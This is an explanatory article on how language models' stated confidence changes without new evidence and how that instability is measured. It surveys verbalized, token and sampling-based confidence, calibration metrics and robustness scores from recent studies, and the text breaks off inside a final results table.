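# Confidence instability in language models: when stated confidence changes without new evidence, and how to measure it

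## What it means for confidence to change without evidence

Confidence instability is a change in a language model's confidence in a claim without any new information relevant to that claim. Language models, the text-generating systems behind products like ChatGPT and Claude, can usually give a probability that an answer is correct when asked. Developers can use these probabilities to decide whether a system should show an answer, withhold it or pass the question to a stronger model. If the probability changes for reasons unrelated to the answer, the system may therefore handle the same answer differently.

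Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, give an extreme case. They asked Mistral-123B, an open-weight model released in November 2024, which element named for figures of Greek mythology has the symbol Ti. They put the question under ten instructions with the same meaning, such as "Answer the question with minimal words" and "Provide an answer with minimal words for the question". The model answered titanium every time. Then they asked how confident it was in that answer. After five of the instructions the model put its confidence at 1.00, and after the other five at 0.00. No version of the prompt contained anything about titanium that the others lacked, and the model was not choosing its words at random. (The question wrongly gives titanium an atomic weight of 22, which is its atomic number. Perhaps that slip left the model's confidence easy to tip over, but the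 slip was there under all ten instructions.)

Stated confidence is far more stable on most questions than on this one. When only the answering instruction varied, the standard deviation of stated confidence was about 0.014, averaged over the models and four sets of questions.

### Three ways to get a number

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Verbalized confidence is the number or phrase the model writes in reply. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for instance, has the model choose from ten phrases, ranging from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). The request also shows the model its earlier answer, which might itself affect the model's confidence.

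Token confidence is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in its answer. Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and anyone with access to these probabilities can look up the ones for the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) instead uses the geometric mean, here 0.71, so that a long answer does not score low just because it is long. A variant called P(True) shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

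To measure sampling agreement, the experimenter asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and calculates the share of answers that match. If 12 of 16 answers amount to "titanium", sampling agreement for titanium is 0.75.

These numbers can differ widely for a single answer. Under the first of the ten instructions, Mistral-123B's stated confidence in titanium was 1.00 and its token confidence was 0.99, but its P(True) was 0.08. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) treats all such signals as proxies for a certainty that nobody can observe directly, and each proxy can fail in a different way.

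A token probability measures how likely words are to come next in a text, not how likely they are to be correct. After a bare question, a model may be likely to begin with "The answer is titanium", in which case the single word "Titanium" gets a low probability however accurate the model is on chemistry questions. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, the mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

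Verbalized confidence avoids that problem, but it assumes that the model can assess its own uncertainty and express it as a number. Models often give high numbers regardless of the question. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of models including the small Gemma-3-4B, found that mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above mean token confidence on the same items.

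Sampling agreement depends on how much randomness the experimenter allows. With none, every sample is identical and agreement is 1 on every question, including those the model knows nothing about. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) state an assumption that research on sampling usually leaves unstated, which is that at the chosen level of randomness, the spread of the model's answers equals its uncertainty about which answer is right. This assumption isn't guaranteed to hold, and a model can also be consistently wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 trivia questions to two models. For four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, three further samples all agreed with the wrong answer. These numbers are tiny, but one such case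 is enough to show that full agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### What counts as evidence

Evidence for or against a claim is information that bears on the claim and was not already available. Information bears on a claim if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false, or vice versa. For a language model, available information includes what itStored in its weights (its numerical parameters) during training and what is in its context (the text it is currently working from). If a model is asked for the chemical symbol for titanium, "It is Tuesday" may be new information, but it isn't evidence because it doesn't bear on the answer. "Ti is the symbol for titanium" does bear on the answer, but it presumably isn't new, since the model's training text would have contained it many times.

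This definition applies easily to paraphrases, provided they have the same meaning. "Who discovered America?" and "Which European first reached America?" seem similar but have different best answers. Xia and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the question unchanged and rewording only the instruction around it.

Repeating a question in a fresh conversation adds nothing either. Within one conversation it is less clear, because people tend to repeat a question when they doubt the answer. A bare objection ("I don't think that's right") raises the same difficulty more sharply. Suppose a model is 80% confident, and suppose users object to 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. After an objection, the probability that the answer is right should fall to

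$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.4} = 0.5.$$

That large drop is rational. If an experimenter objects to every answer, right or wrong, the objection is worthless as evidence and the probability should stay at 0.8. But the model has no access to the experimenter's script, so a fall in confidence after a scripted objection does not by itself prove irrationality. Whether the fall is irrational depends on whether the objector could plausibly know better, and whether the fall is larger than such an objector would warrant.

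A model's own earlier answer usually gives it no new information about the world, because the same weights produced the answer and are now judging it. The exception is when the model reached the answer through, say, a thousand tokens of reasoning and only the answer remains in the context. The answer then records work that the model has not redone, so the model may reasonably rely on it. The model has no such reason to rely on an answer it wrote without reasoning first.

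Further reasoning is the hardest case. Take the claim that 2021 is a prime number. About 13% of numbers near 2021 are prime, and among those not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, about 49% are. Someone who has checked only those three divisors should therefore be about 50% confident. If they then find that 43 × 47 = 2021, their confidence should drop to zero, even though they have received no outside information. The ideal reasoner in probability theory has already worked out every consequence of what it knows (philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience), but people and language models have not. So we can't require that their confidence change only when they receive outside information.

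### Two standards

Invariance is the requirement that the same information should give the same confidence. Matta and colleagues write it as two equations. If $x$ and $x'$ are prompts with the same meaning, $y$ and $y'$ are answers with the same meaning, and $\hat c$ is the measured confidence, then

$$\hat c(x, y) = \hat c(x', y) \quad\text{and}\quad \hat c(x, y) = \hat c(x, y').$$

Xia and colleagues use a looser form, in which the two confidences may differ by some small tolerance.

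Invariance alone is easy to satisfy, since a model that replies "0.95" to everything passes. A similar problem arose in Matta and colleagues' test of Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. Stated confidence changed by only 0.025 between paraphrases, compared with 0.163 for sampling agreement, but nearly all the stated values were at the extremes and had little room to move. Xia and colleagues therefore also require sensitivity, which means that confidence should change when the meaning of the answer changes.

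The martingale property covers the cases in which something does arrive. It requires that the expected value of a later belief equal the present belief. Let $H$ be the claim and let $X$ stand for whatever the reasoner will have learned or worked out by some later time. The belief now is $P(H)$ and the later belief will be $P(H \mid X)$. By the law of total expectation,

$$E[P(H \mid X)] = \sum_x P(X = x)\, P(H \mid X = x)$$
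$$= \sum_x P(H, X = x) = P(H).$$

Suppose a reasoner gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and is about to see a test result that will move it to 0.9 or 0.3 with equal chance. A test that comes out positive for 75% of true claims and 12.5% of false ones would do this. The average of the two outcomes is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, which matches the current belief, as it should. If the reasoner instead expected the rise to 0.9 with a probability of 70%, the average would be 0.72, and the reasoner should already hold 0.72. Beliefs can move a great deal under this standard, but the reasoner should not be able to predict that they will rise or fall on average.

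If no new information arrives and nobody reasons any further, $X$ has only one possible value, so the later belief must equal the present one, as invariance requires. If the reasoner does keep reasoning, invariance no longer applies, but the martingale property still does. Our divisor-checker at 49% will end at 0 or 1, which the martingale property allows. It would be suspicious if, over many such problems, confidence in the reasoner's first answer reliably rose as the reasoning went on.

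*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looks for this pattern in chain-of-thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer, by regressing the change in belief on the starting belief. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the same property to a model that reads its own earlier answers before answering again. Those answers may raise or lower the model's probabilities in a given run, but the average over runs should not change.

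The theorem is about the reasoner's own expectation. Kim and colleagues can respect that because they draw the future answers from the model itself. An average over many questions with real outside evidence does not measure the model's own expectation. If a model's starting beliefs are too extreme, sound evidence will tend to pull them back toward the middle, and an observer who knows this can predict the movement even though the model could not. Such a result does reveal a fault, but it may be in the starting beliefs rather than the updating.

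### Scatter, shifts and changed answers

Suppose a model rates its confidence in the same answer five times and gives 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. The variation around the mean of 0.75 is random scatter, which has no consistent direction and averages out over repetitions. The experimenter then adds an irrelevant condition, such as a line telling the model that it wrote the answer itself, and the ratings become 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. The mean has risen by 0.15, which is a systematic shift that more repetitions would make clearer. A single before-and-after pair from these ratings could show anything from a fall of 0.05 to a rise of 0.35, so one pair can't reliably show the size or direction of the shift.

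The made-up condition has a real counterpart. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model saw a question with an identical answer placed in either the assistant's part of the conversation or the user's. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's part, for every model and every measure. The average difference was 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for stated percentages and 0.268 for phrases. Averaging over repetitions would not remove a difference like this.

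Scatter can occur without random sampling. The titanium jumps happened with sampling switched off, and a wording that raises confidence on one question may lower it on the next. Scatter also doesn't fully preserve the martingale property. If a model's reports hover around 0.75, we can predict that a report of 0.85 will probably be followed by a lower one.

A changed answer can also look like a change in confidence. If a model says "titanium, 0.9" and later "tantalum, 0.6", it has given confidences in two different claims, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. One remedy is to fix the answer and ask only for the model's confidence in it. When Meyer and colleagues did this with equivalent prompts, confidence moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. These shifts would have changed the decision on 4% to 9% of answers in a system that accepted answers at 0.8 or above.

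Another remedy is to keep only the prompts that produced the same answer, as Xia and colleagues do in their main test of robustness. They kept between 64% and 88% of prompts, depending on the question set. The discarded prompts changed the model's answer, probably on questions where it was least certain, so the result describes the more stable part of the data.

### Calibration is a different property

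Calibration compares confidence with the truth. A model is calibrated if, of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Take ten answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. For two groups of equal size with gaps of 0.1 and 0.2, ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

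The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The four correct answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, and the wrong one contributes 0.81. The two correct answers at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each, and the three wrong ones contribute 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.225. Lower is better for both scores.

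AUROC measures discrimination, the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting one half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, so AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71, compared with 0.5 for chance.

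Now let the model say 0.6 for all ten answers, which is exactly its overall accuracy.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.6, as above | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

If a model states the same confidence for every answer, and that confidence equals its overall accuracy, its expected calibration error (ECE) is perfect and its confidence never changes. That confidence is still useless, because it doesn't separate good answers from bad. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found something close to this in small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters). The models' stated confidence looked well calibrated because it clustered near the base rate, but it discriminated poorly.

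None of these scores detects instability directly. Suppose that on a second asking, two of the correct answers and the one wrong answer at 0.9 trade places with the two correct answers and one of the wrong answers at 0.6. Six of the ten confidences have moved by 0.3, and ECE, Brier score and AUROC are all exactly what they were. (Scatter unrelated to correctness does have a cost on average, since it raises the expected Brier score by its variance.)

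### Is there a belief behind the number?

He and colleagues use "belief" loosely, for what a model expresses in its output, and leave open whether models hold beliefs as people do. This definition is enough for measuring instability, but how to interpret the measurements depends on whether a model's stated confidence reflects something stable.

Some evidence suggests that models have an underlying confidence that their stated confidence can misreport. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a latent belief from some of a model's outputs and test how well it predicts the others. They find that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and that these predictions are generally better for more capable models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work on models' internals according to which the model computes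 its confidence while writing the answer, stores it at positions next to the answer and retrieves it when asked. On this view, a stated confidence of 0.00 in titanium misreports an internal confidence that was sound.

The rival view is that asking a model for its confidence produces the number it states, and that the model had no single value beforehand. Matta and colleagues added up the confidence that Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking stated for all the different answers it had given to one question. At most one of them can be right, so the sum should not exceed 1. On average it was about 6, as it would be if the model were nearly certain of six incompatible answers.

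*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports a related failure in open-weight models. The experiments lead a model to the same prediction in different ways, such as by listing observations or summarizing them, and then measure how new evidence changes that prediction. For models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary had the same weight as a few dozen written-out observations, whether it reported 8 observations or 64. The models seem to retain the answer without the evidence behind it, and to work out its weight again from the text in the context.

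Whether language models have stable beliefs behind their stated confidence is unsettled. Matta and colleagues point out that incoherent reports may come from incoherent beliefs or from a bad way of measuring coherent ones. In their comparison of nine further models, the smaller ones were more sensitive to changes of wording, which fits the idea that beliefs become steadier as models become more capable. But *Same Answer, Different Future* found no improvement with size up to 32 billion parameters, which is still small by the standards of 2026. If a model has a stable belief, averaging its confidence over many wordings should cancel the scatter and come closer to that belief, apart from any shift common to all the wordings. Otherwise, the average only reflects the wordings the experimenter chose.

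## Asking for the same probability again

The simplest way to test whether a model's confidence is stable is to send it the same request several times, each time in a new conversation. None of the earlier replies are in the context, so a model with stable confidence would give the same number every time. If the numbers differ, the variation must come from how the system produces its replies.

### Where the variation comes from

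The most obvious cause is random sampling. The probabilities for the next token come from scores, $z_i$ for each possible token $i$, and a setting called temperature, $T$, controls the conversion:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose a model is about to write its confidence, and at temperature 1 it gives "80" a probability of 0.6, "90" a probability of 0.3 and "70" a probability of 0.1. Over many runs, its stated confidence will have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the standard deviation falls to 4.3 points. At temperature zero, the software always picks "80".

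The spread of the reports therefore depends on the temperature as well as the model. A fair comparison between two models requires the same temperature for both, but some providers don't let users set it, so Meyer and colleagues had to run Claude Sonnet 5 at its provider's default temperature.

If the model reasons in writing before it gives a number, randomness enters earlier, during the reasoning. One run may start with a fact that supports the answer and another with a doubt, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that start. The final number can therefore differ between runs even when the reasoning in each run almost determines it. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured the uncertainty that remained when two older models began to write their number after two to four sentences of reasoning. The entropy of the number's first token averaged 0.90 bits for GPT-4o-mini and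 0.68 bits for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. These averages exclude cases in which the token was practically certain, so the averages over all cases are lower.

At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so every run should be identical. Runs can still differ because computers round the result of each addition, which means the order of the additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because each sum rounds down, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. A provider's server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the hardware adds the same numbers. The tokens' scores then differ in their last digits. This changes the chosen token only when two tokens are almost tied, but a long piece of reasoning will probably contain a near-tie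 somewhere, and the two texts can diverge after the first different token.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends repeat tests even at temperature zero. It adds that providers sometimes update a model without announcing it. Repeat tests can also make a model look more stable than it is, because some systems store a reply and return it when the same request arrives, without running the model again.

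The request itself may change slightly between repetitions. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used GPT-6.1 Sol through OpenAI's Codex program and found that the program's entry for the model alternated within minutes between two versions with different base instructions and context window sizes. Jhang didn't test whether this affected the answers.

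### The standard deviation within a question

The usual measure is the standard deviation of a model's reports on one question, averaged over all the questions. If the model reports confidences $c_{q1}, \dots, c_{qn}$ on question $q$, with mean $\bar c_q$, and there are $Q$ questions, then

$$s_q = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_{qi}-\bar c_q)^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \bar s = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} s_q.$$

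Suppose a model reports confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 in the same answer. Their mean is 0.8, and the squared differences from it are 0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0, which sum to 0.06. The report of 0.6 accounts for two thirds of that sum. Dividing the sum by 4 gives a variance of 0.015, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.122. (Dividing by 5 would tend to underestimate the spread, because the mean is calculated from the same five reports.) A system that shows answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 would show this answer four times and withhold it once.

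The average standard deviation over questions can hide a few very unstable questions. If a model's standard deviation is 0.01 on 95 questions and 0.30 on another five, the average is 0.0245, the same as for a model with 0.0245 on every question. But the first model might report 0.9 and then 0.3 on one of the five unstable questions, while the second model's answers to the same question would almost never differ by more than 0.1. It helps to report both the average and the number of questions with a standard deviation above some level, such as 0.1.

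Repeated tests of coding ability suggest that this kind of unevenness is common. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran 16 models five times on the same coding problems. For about 80% of problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, so all the variation was in the remaining fifth. The study measured passes and failures rather than confidence, but I see no reason to expect variation in confidence to be spread more evenly.

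Comparing the averages of whole runs hides even more of the instability. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) put 10,000 questions to models in six rounds and summarized accuracy and confidence for each round. If confidence on each question varied independently and as much as in the five reports above, a round's average would have a standard deviation of only 0.122/√10,000, or about 0.001. The averages would be almost identical across rounds however unstable the individual reports were.

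### Why reports vary most near one half

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran an early version of the repeat test on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two LLaMA-2 models, all now long out of date. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics and society. In a typical prompt, they asked for the probability that the weather would be cold on a randomly selected day in 2025. Other prompts were about combinations, such as rainy and cold. They sent each prompt to each model five times at temperature 1.

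For all four models, reports varied most when they averaged about 0.5 and least when they averaged close to 0 or 1, so their variance plotted against their mean formed an upside-down U. People's repeated judgments show the same pattern. Larger models' reports varied less than those of smaller models from the same family.

Psychologists have explained the human pattern by supposing that people estimate a probability from a few imagined cases. Someone who wants to know how likely a cold day is might call $k$ days to mind and report the share that were cold. Suppose each imagined day is cold with probability $p$, independently of the others. One day then counts as 1 with probability $p$ and as 0 otherwise, which has a variance of $p(1-p)$. The average of $k$ such days has a variance of

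$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}.$$

The reports vary most when $p$ is one half. With ten imagined days, the standard deviation of the report is 0.16 for $p = 0.5$, 0.09 for $p = 0.9$ and 0.03 for $p = 0.99$. The five reports in the earlier example, with a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.015, would correspond to $(0.8 \times 0.2)/0.015$, or about 11 imagined cases.

Zhu and Griffiths favor a version called the Bayesian Sampler, in which people combine the imagined cases with a prior expectation. In its simplest form the prior works like $2\beta$ extra cases, half of them cold. If $x$ of the $k$ imagined days are cold, the report is $(x+\beta)/(k+2\beta)$, with

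$$\text{mean} = \frac{kp+\beta}{k+2\beta} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{variance} = \frac{k\,p(1-p)}{(k+2\beta)^2}.$$

With $k = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, reports for an event with a probability of 0.9 average 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The prior reduces the scatter slightly but pulls reports toward one half, and averaging repeated reports doesn't remove that shift.

The shift makes reports about related events inconsistent. The probability of A, plus the probability of B without A, minus the probability of A or B, must equal zero. Under the Bayesian Sampler, each of the three reports is the underlying probability multiplied by a common factor, plus the constant $\beta/(k+2\beta)$. Two of these constants are added and one is subtracted, so the total should be 0.083 in this example. Zhu and Griffiths found deviations of this kind in all four models. As in people, they were larger for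 sums in which the added terms outnumbered the subtracted terms by more.

I don't think the upside-down U is strong evidence that language models do anything like this. Because reports must lie between 0 and 1, those that average 0.98 can't have a long-run standard deviation above 0.14, while those that average 0.5 can have one as high as 0.5. Almost any source of scatter would therefore produce a similar curve. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data also fit a rival account, in which people misread some of the imagined cases at random. When a model replies with a bare number, its own calculation involves no random draws, and the software adds the randomness when it picks a token. The imagined cases may describe the shape of the model's probabilities over possible numbers, but not how the model produces those probabilities.

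### Repeat tests on current models

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 give current models the same confidence request more than once, and the clearest examples ask only twice, as a check within a larger experiment. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang described a scene and asked how likely a further statement about it was, sometimes after adding a sentence of new information. For 20 of the scenes, Jhang sent every request twice. The two reported probabilities differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

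The standard deviation of two numbers is their difference divided by √2, so the average standard deviations within a question were about 6.8 and 5.4 points for the two small models and 1.6 points for the current frontier model. Estimates from only two reports are too low on average, by about a fifth if the reports are normally distributed. The frontier model was much steadier, though its provider's sampling settings may also have contributed.

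Jhang's study of multiple estimates covers more models and counts how often they gave exactly the same number twice. The table below covers three of the study's five experiments: calculations from stated base rates and test accuracies, judgments about a described person or a pair of events, and judgments about the outcome of an everyday situation. (The other two asked for factual quantities, which aren't probabilities, and for the probability that one of two options was better for someone.)

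| Model | Calculations (of 48) | People and events (of 48) | Everyday outcomes (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 | 26 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41 | 17 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 48 | 17 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 48 | 21 | 60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45 | 11 | 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44 | 22 | 56 |

Whether a model gave the same probability again depended more on the kind of question than on the model. Even Qwen3-8B, at temperature 0.6, did so on 44 of 48 calculations, presumably because different lines of reasoning reach the same correct answer. GPT-6.1 Sol did so on only 26 of 48 judgments about people and events, which no calculation could settle.

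Researchers more often repeat a question and compare the answers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tested models as judges, counted no changes in 96 repetitions for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, two for Claude Sonnet 5 and five for GPT-5.4. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 gave the same answer to the same question 93.7% of the time and GPT-5-mini 75.1%. When the experimenters replaced the second prompt with an equivalent one, agreement for GPT-5 fell to 85.7%. The repeat test shows that the new wording didn't cause all of this disagreement, since GPT-5 disagreed with itself on 6.3% of questions even when the prompt stayed the same. Experiments on confidence need the same kind of baseline, but agreement between answers can't provide it, because a model can keep its answer while its confidence in it changes.

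### Round numbers and crowded ends

Exact matches can make a model look more stable than it is, because rounding hides many small changes in confidence. Jhang cites earlier work which found that stated confidence is mostly a multiple of 5 and mostly between 80% and 100%. If a model's underlying confidence varies between 88% and 92%, and the model rounds it to the nearest multiple of 5, it will report 90% every time. Rounding also enlarges a few small changes, such as one from 87% to 88%, which the model would report as a change from 85% to 90%.

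One way around this is to ask for five estimates with weights and take the weighted average, which is rarely a round number. When Jhang did this on the everyday outcomes, exact matches fell from 70 to 32 for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 45 to 6 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 60 to 2 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort. This drop doesn't necessarily mean the reports became less stable. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, the average difference between GPT-6.1 Sol's two reports was 2.3 points with a single estimate and 2.0 with five. The average difference is a better measure of stability than the number of exact matches.

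Reports near 0% or 100% cause a different problem, since they have little room to change. A quarter of the requests about everyday outcomes told the model that something had happened and then asked how likely it was. In the main run, GPT-6.1 Sol's average on these requests was exactly 100%, compared with about 75% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If GPT-6.1 Sol also answered 100% every time on the repeats, these requests would account for 24 of its 70 matches. Excluding them would leave 46 matches in 72 pairs, lowering its match rate from 73% to 64%.

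Crowding is common on less artificial questions too. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, about 25% of GPT-6.1 Sol's reports, 30% of Qwen3-8B's and 42% of OLMo-2-7B's were at most 5% or at least 95%. Crowding may partly explain why OLMo-2-7B looked steadier than Qwen3-8B. These extreme reports also limit how far the Bayesian Sampler could apply to these models. With $k = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, no report can exceed 11/12, or about 92%. A report of 95% requires $k$ to be at least 18 times $\beta$, so the prior would have to be very weak compared with the number of imagined cases.

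The formula for the variance suggests that a fairer comparison would divide the variance of the reports by $\bar c(1-\bar c)$, where $\bar c$ is their mean. A model that averages 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.02 looks more than three times as steady as one that averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.07, but both ratios are about 0.02. If every report is 100%, the ratio is zero divided by zero, and repeating the question can't show whether the model's confidence is stable or has reached the top of the scale.

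## Changing the prompt around the same answer

If a model's confidence varies more across paraphrases of a prompt than across repeated runs of the same prompt, the extra variation comes from the wording.

This test only works if the answer stays the same too, because confidences in different answers aren't comparable. A changed answer can also hide instability. If a model outputs "titanium, 0.8" and later "tantalum, 0.8", the stated confidence is the same, but 80% confidence in tantalum leaves at most 20% for titanium.

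An experimenter can hold the answer fixed by discarding the wordings that changed it, or by putting a chosen answer into a new request and asking the model how likely it is to be correct. With access to token probabilities, the experimenter can also feed the answer to the model one token at a time and look up the probability of each token. The last two methods keep every question, but they may measure confidence in an answer that the model wouldn't have given under the wording being tested.

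### Scores for robustness, stability and sensitivity

Xia and colleagues compared ten methods of measuring confidence on eleven models, using 1,000 test questions from each of four sets of short factual questions. Their score for robustness to prompts, P-RB, starts from the standard deviation of confidence across prompts. If $c_{ij}$ is the confidence in the same answer to question $i$ under prompt $j$, and there are $N$ questions, then

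$$\text{P-RB} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{Std}_j(c_{ij}).$$

The standard deviation here divides by the number of values, not by that number minus one. If four prompts give confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, each value is 0.1 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.1 and P-RB is 0.9. For the titanium question, where five prompts gave 1.00 and five gave 0.00, the standard deviation is 0.5 and P-RB is 0.5. No set of confidences between 0 and 1 can score lower, so the scale runs from 0.5 to 1, and a score of 0.9 is one-fifth of the way from the best possible score to the worst.

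Xia and colleagues prove that if no two confidences in the same answer differ by more than $\varepsilon$, P-RB is at least $1 - \varepsilon/2$. A high P-RB doesn't guarantee that confidence is stable on every question, because P-RB is an average over questions. A set with one question like the titanium one and 49 on which confidence never changes would score 0.99.

The other two scores keep the prompt fixed and vary the answer. The model answers each question ten times with some randomness, GPT-4o sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning, and the method under test assigns a confidence to each answer. (Two people checked a sample of the groupings and approved 97.5% and 96.5% of them.) Stability, A-STB, is calculated like P-RB, but from the standard deviation within the largest group. Sensitivity, A-SST, compares the largest group $L$ with the smallest group $S$. If $D(A, B)$ is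 the average absolute difference between the confidence in an answer from $A$ and the confidence in an answer from $B$, then

$$\text{A-SST} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| D(L_i, S_i) - D(L_i, L_i) \right|.$$

Suppose a model is asked which type of lens is thicker at its edges than in the middle. It answers "Concave", "Concave lens" and "A concave lens" with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and "Convex" twice with confidences of 0.4 and 0.2. The three concave answers have a standard deviation of 0.082, so A-STB is 1 − 0.082, or 0.918. The six differences between a concave and a convex answer average 0.5. The absolute differences within the concave group average 0.089 over nine ordered pairs, which include each answer paired with itself. A-SST is 0.5 − 0.089, or 0.411.

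None of these scores requires the experimenter to know the right answer. This makes them easy to use, but a method can get perfect scores with its confidence exactly backwards. When Xia and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B the lens question, it stated a confidence of 1.00 in "Convex", which is wrong, and 0.00 in both "Concave" and "Concave lens". A-STB and A-SST were both 1.00.

### A constant is perfectly stable

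Xia and colleagues use a simulation to show why stability is not useful without sensitivity. The simulation has 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Each question has a difficulty $d$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each answer is correct with probability $1-d$. They treat all correct answers to a question as having one meaning and all wrong answers as having another.

Four artificial estimators then rate the answers. The oracle gives correct answers 1 and incorrect answers 0. The "constant" estimator gives every answer $1-d$, where $d$ is the question's difficulty. The random estimator gives each answer 1 with probability $1-d$ and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether the answer is correct. The "prior" estimator gives every answer 0.5.

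| Estimator | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant for each question | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Prior | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The prior estimator is as stable as the oracle, but its confidence gives no information about which answers are correct. The constant estimator is more troubling because it also scores well on calibration and discrimination. Its AUROC of 0.83 comes entirely from separating easy questions from hard ones, and it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

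Xia and colleagues call such an estimator uninformative in practice, which seems too strong. A system that only has to decide which questions to pass to a person could make good use of it, but it would be useless to a system that has to choose between several answers to one question or detect that a particular answer is wrong.

The random estimator's sensitivity of 0.18 is also misleading. Its ratings don't depend on the answer, but the absolute value in the formula turns chance differences in either direction into positive scores. Without the absolute value, its expected score would be only about 0.06, which comes from pairing each answer with itself. Small values of A-SST are therefore weak evidence that a method responds to meaning.

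### How real methods compare

Besides stated confidence, token confidence and P(True), Xia and colleagues tested several methods that need training on answers marked right or wrong. Platt scaling passes the token confidence through an S-shaped curve with two fitted numbers. Calib1 is a separate small model that takes the text of the question and answer as input. SAPLMA uses the language model's internal activations at the last token of its answer. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", uses the activations at the last token of the question, before the model answers. The table shows averages across the models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

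| Method | P-RB | A-STB | A-SST | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
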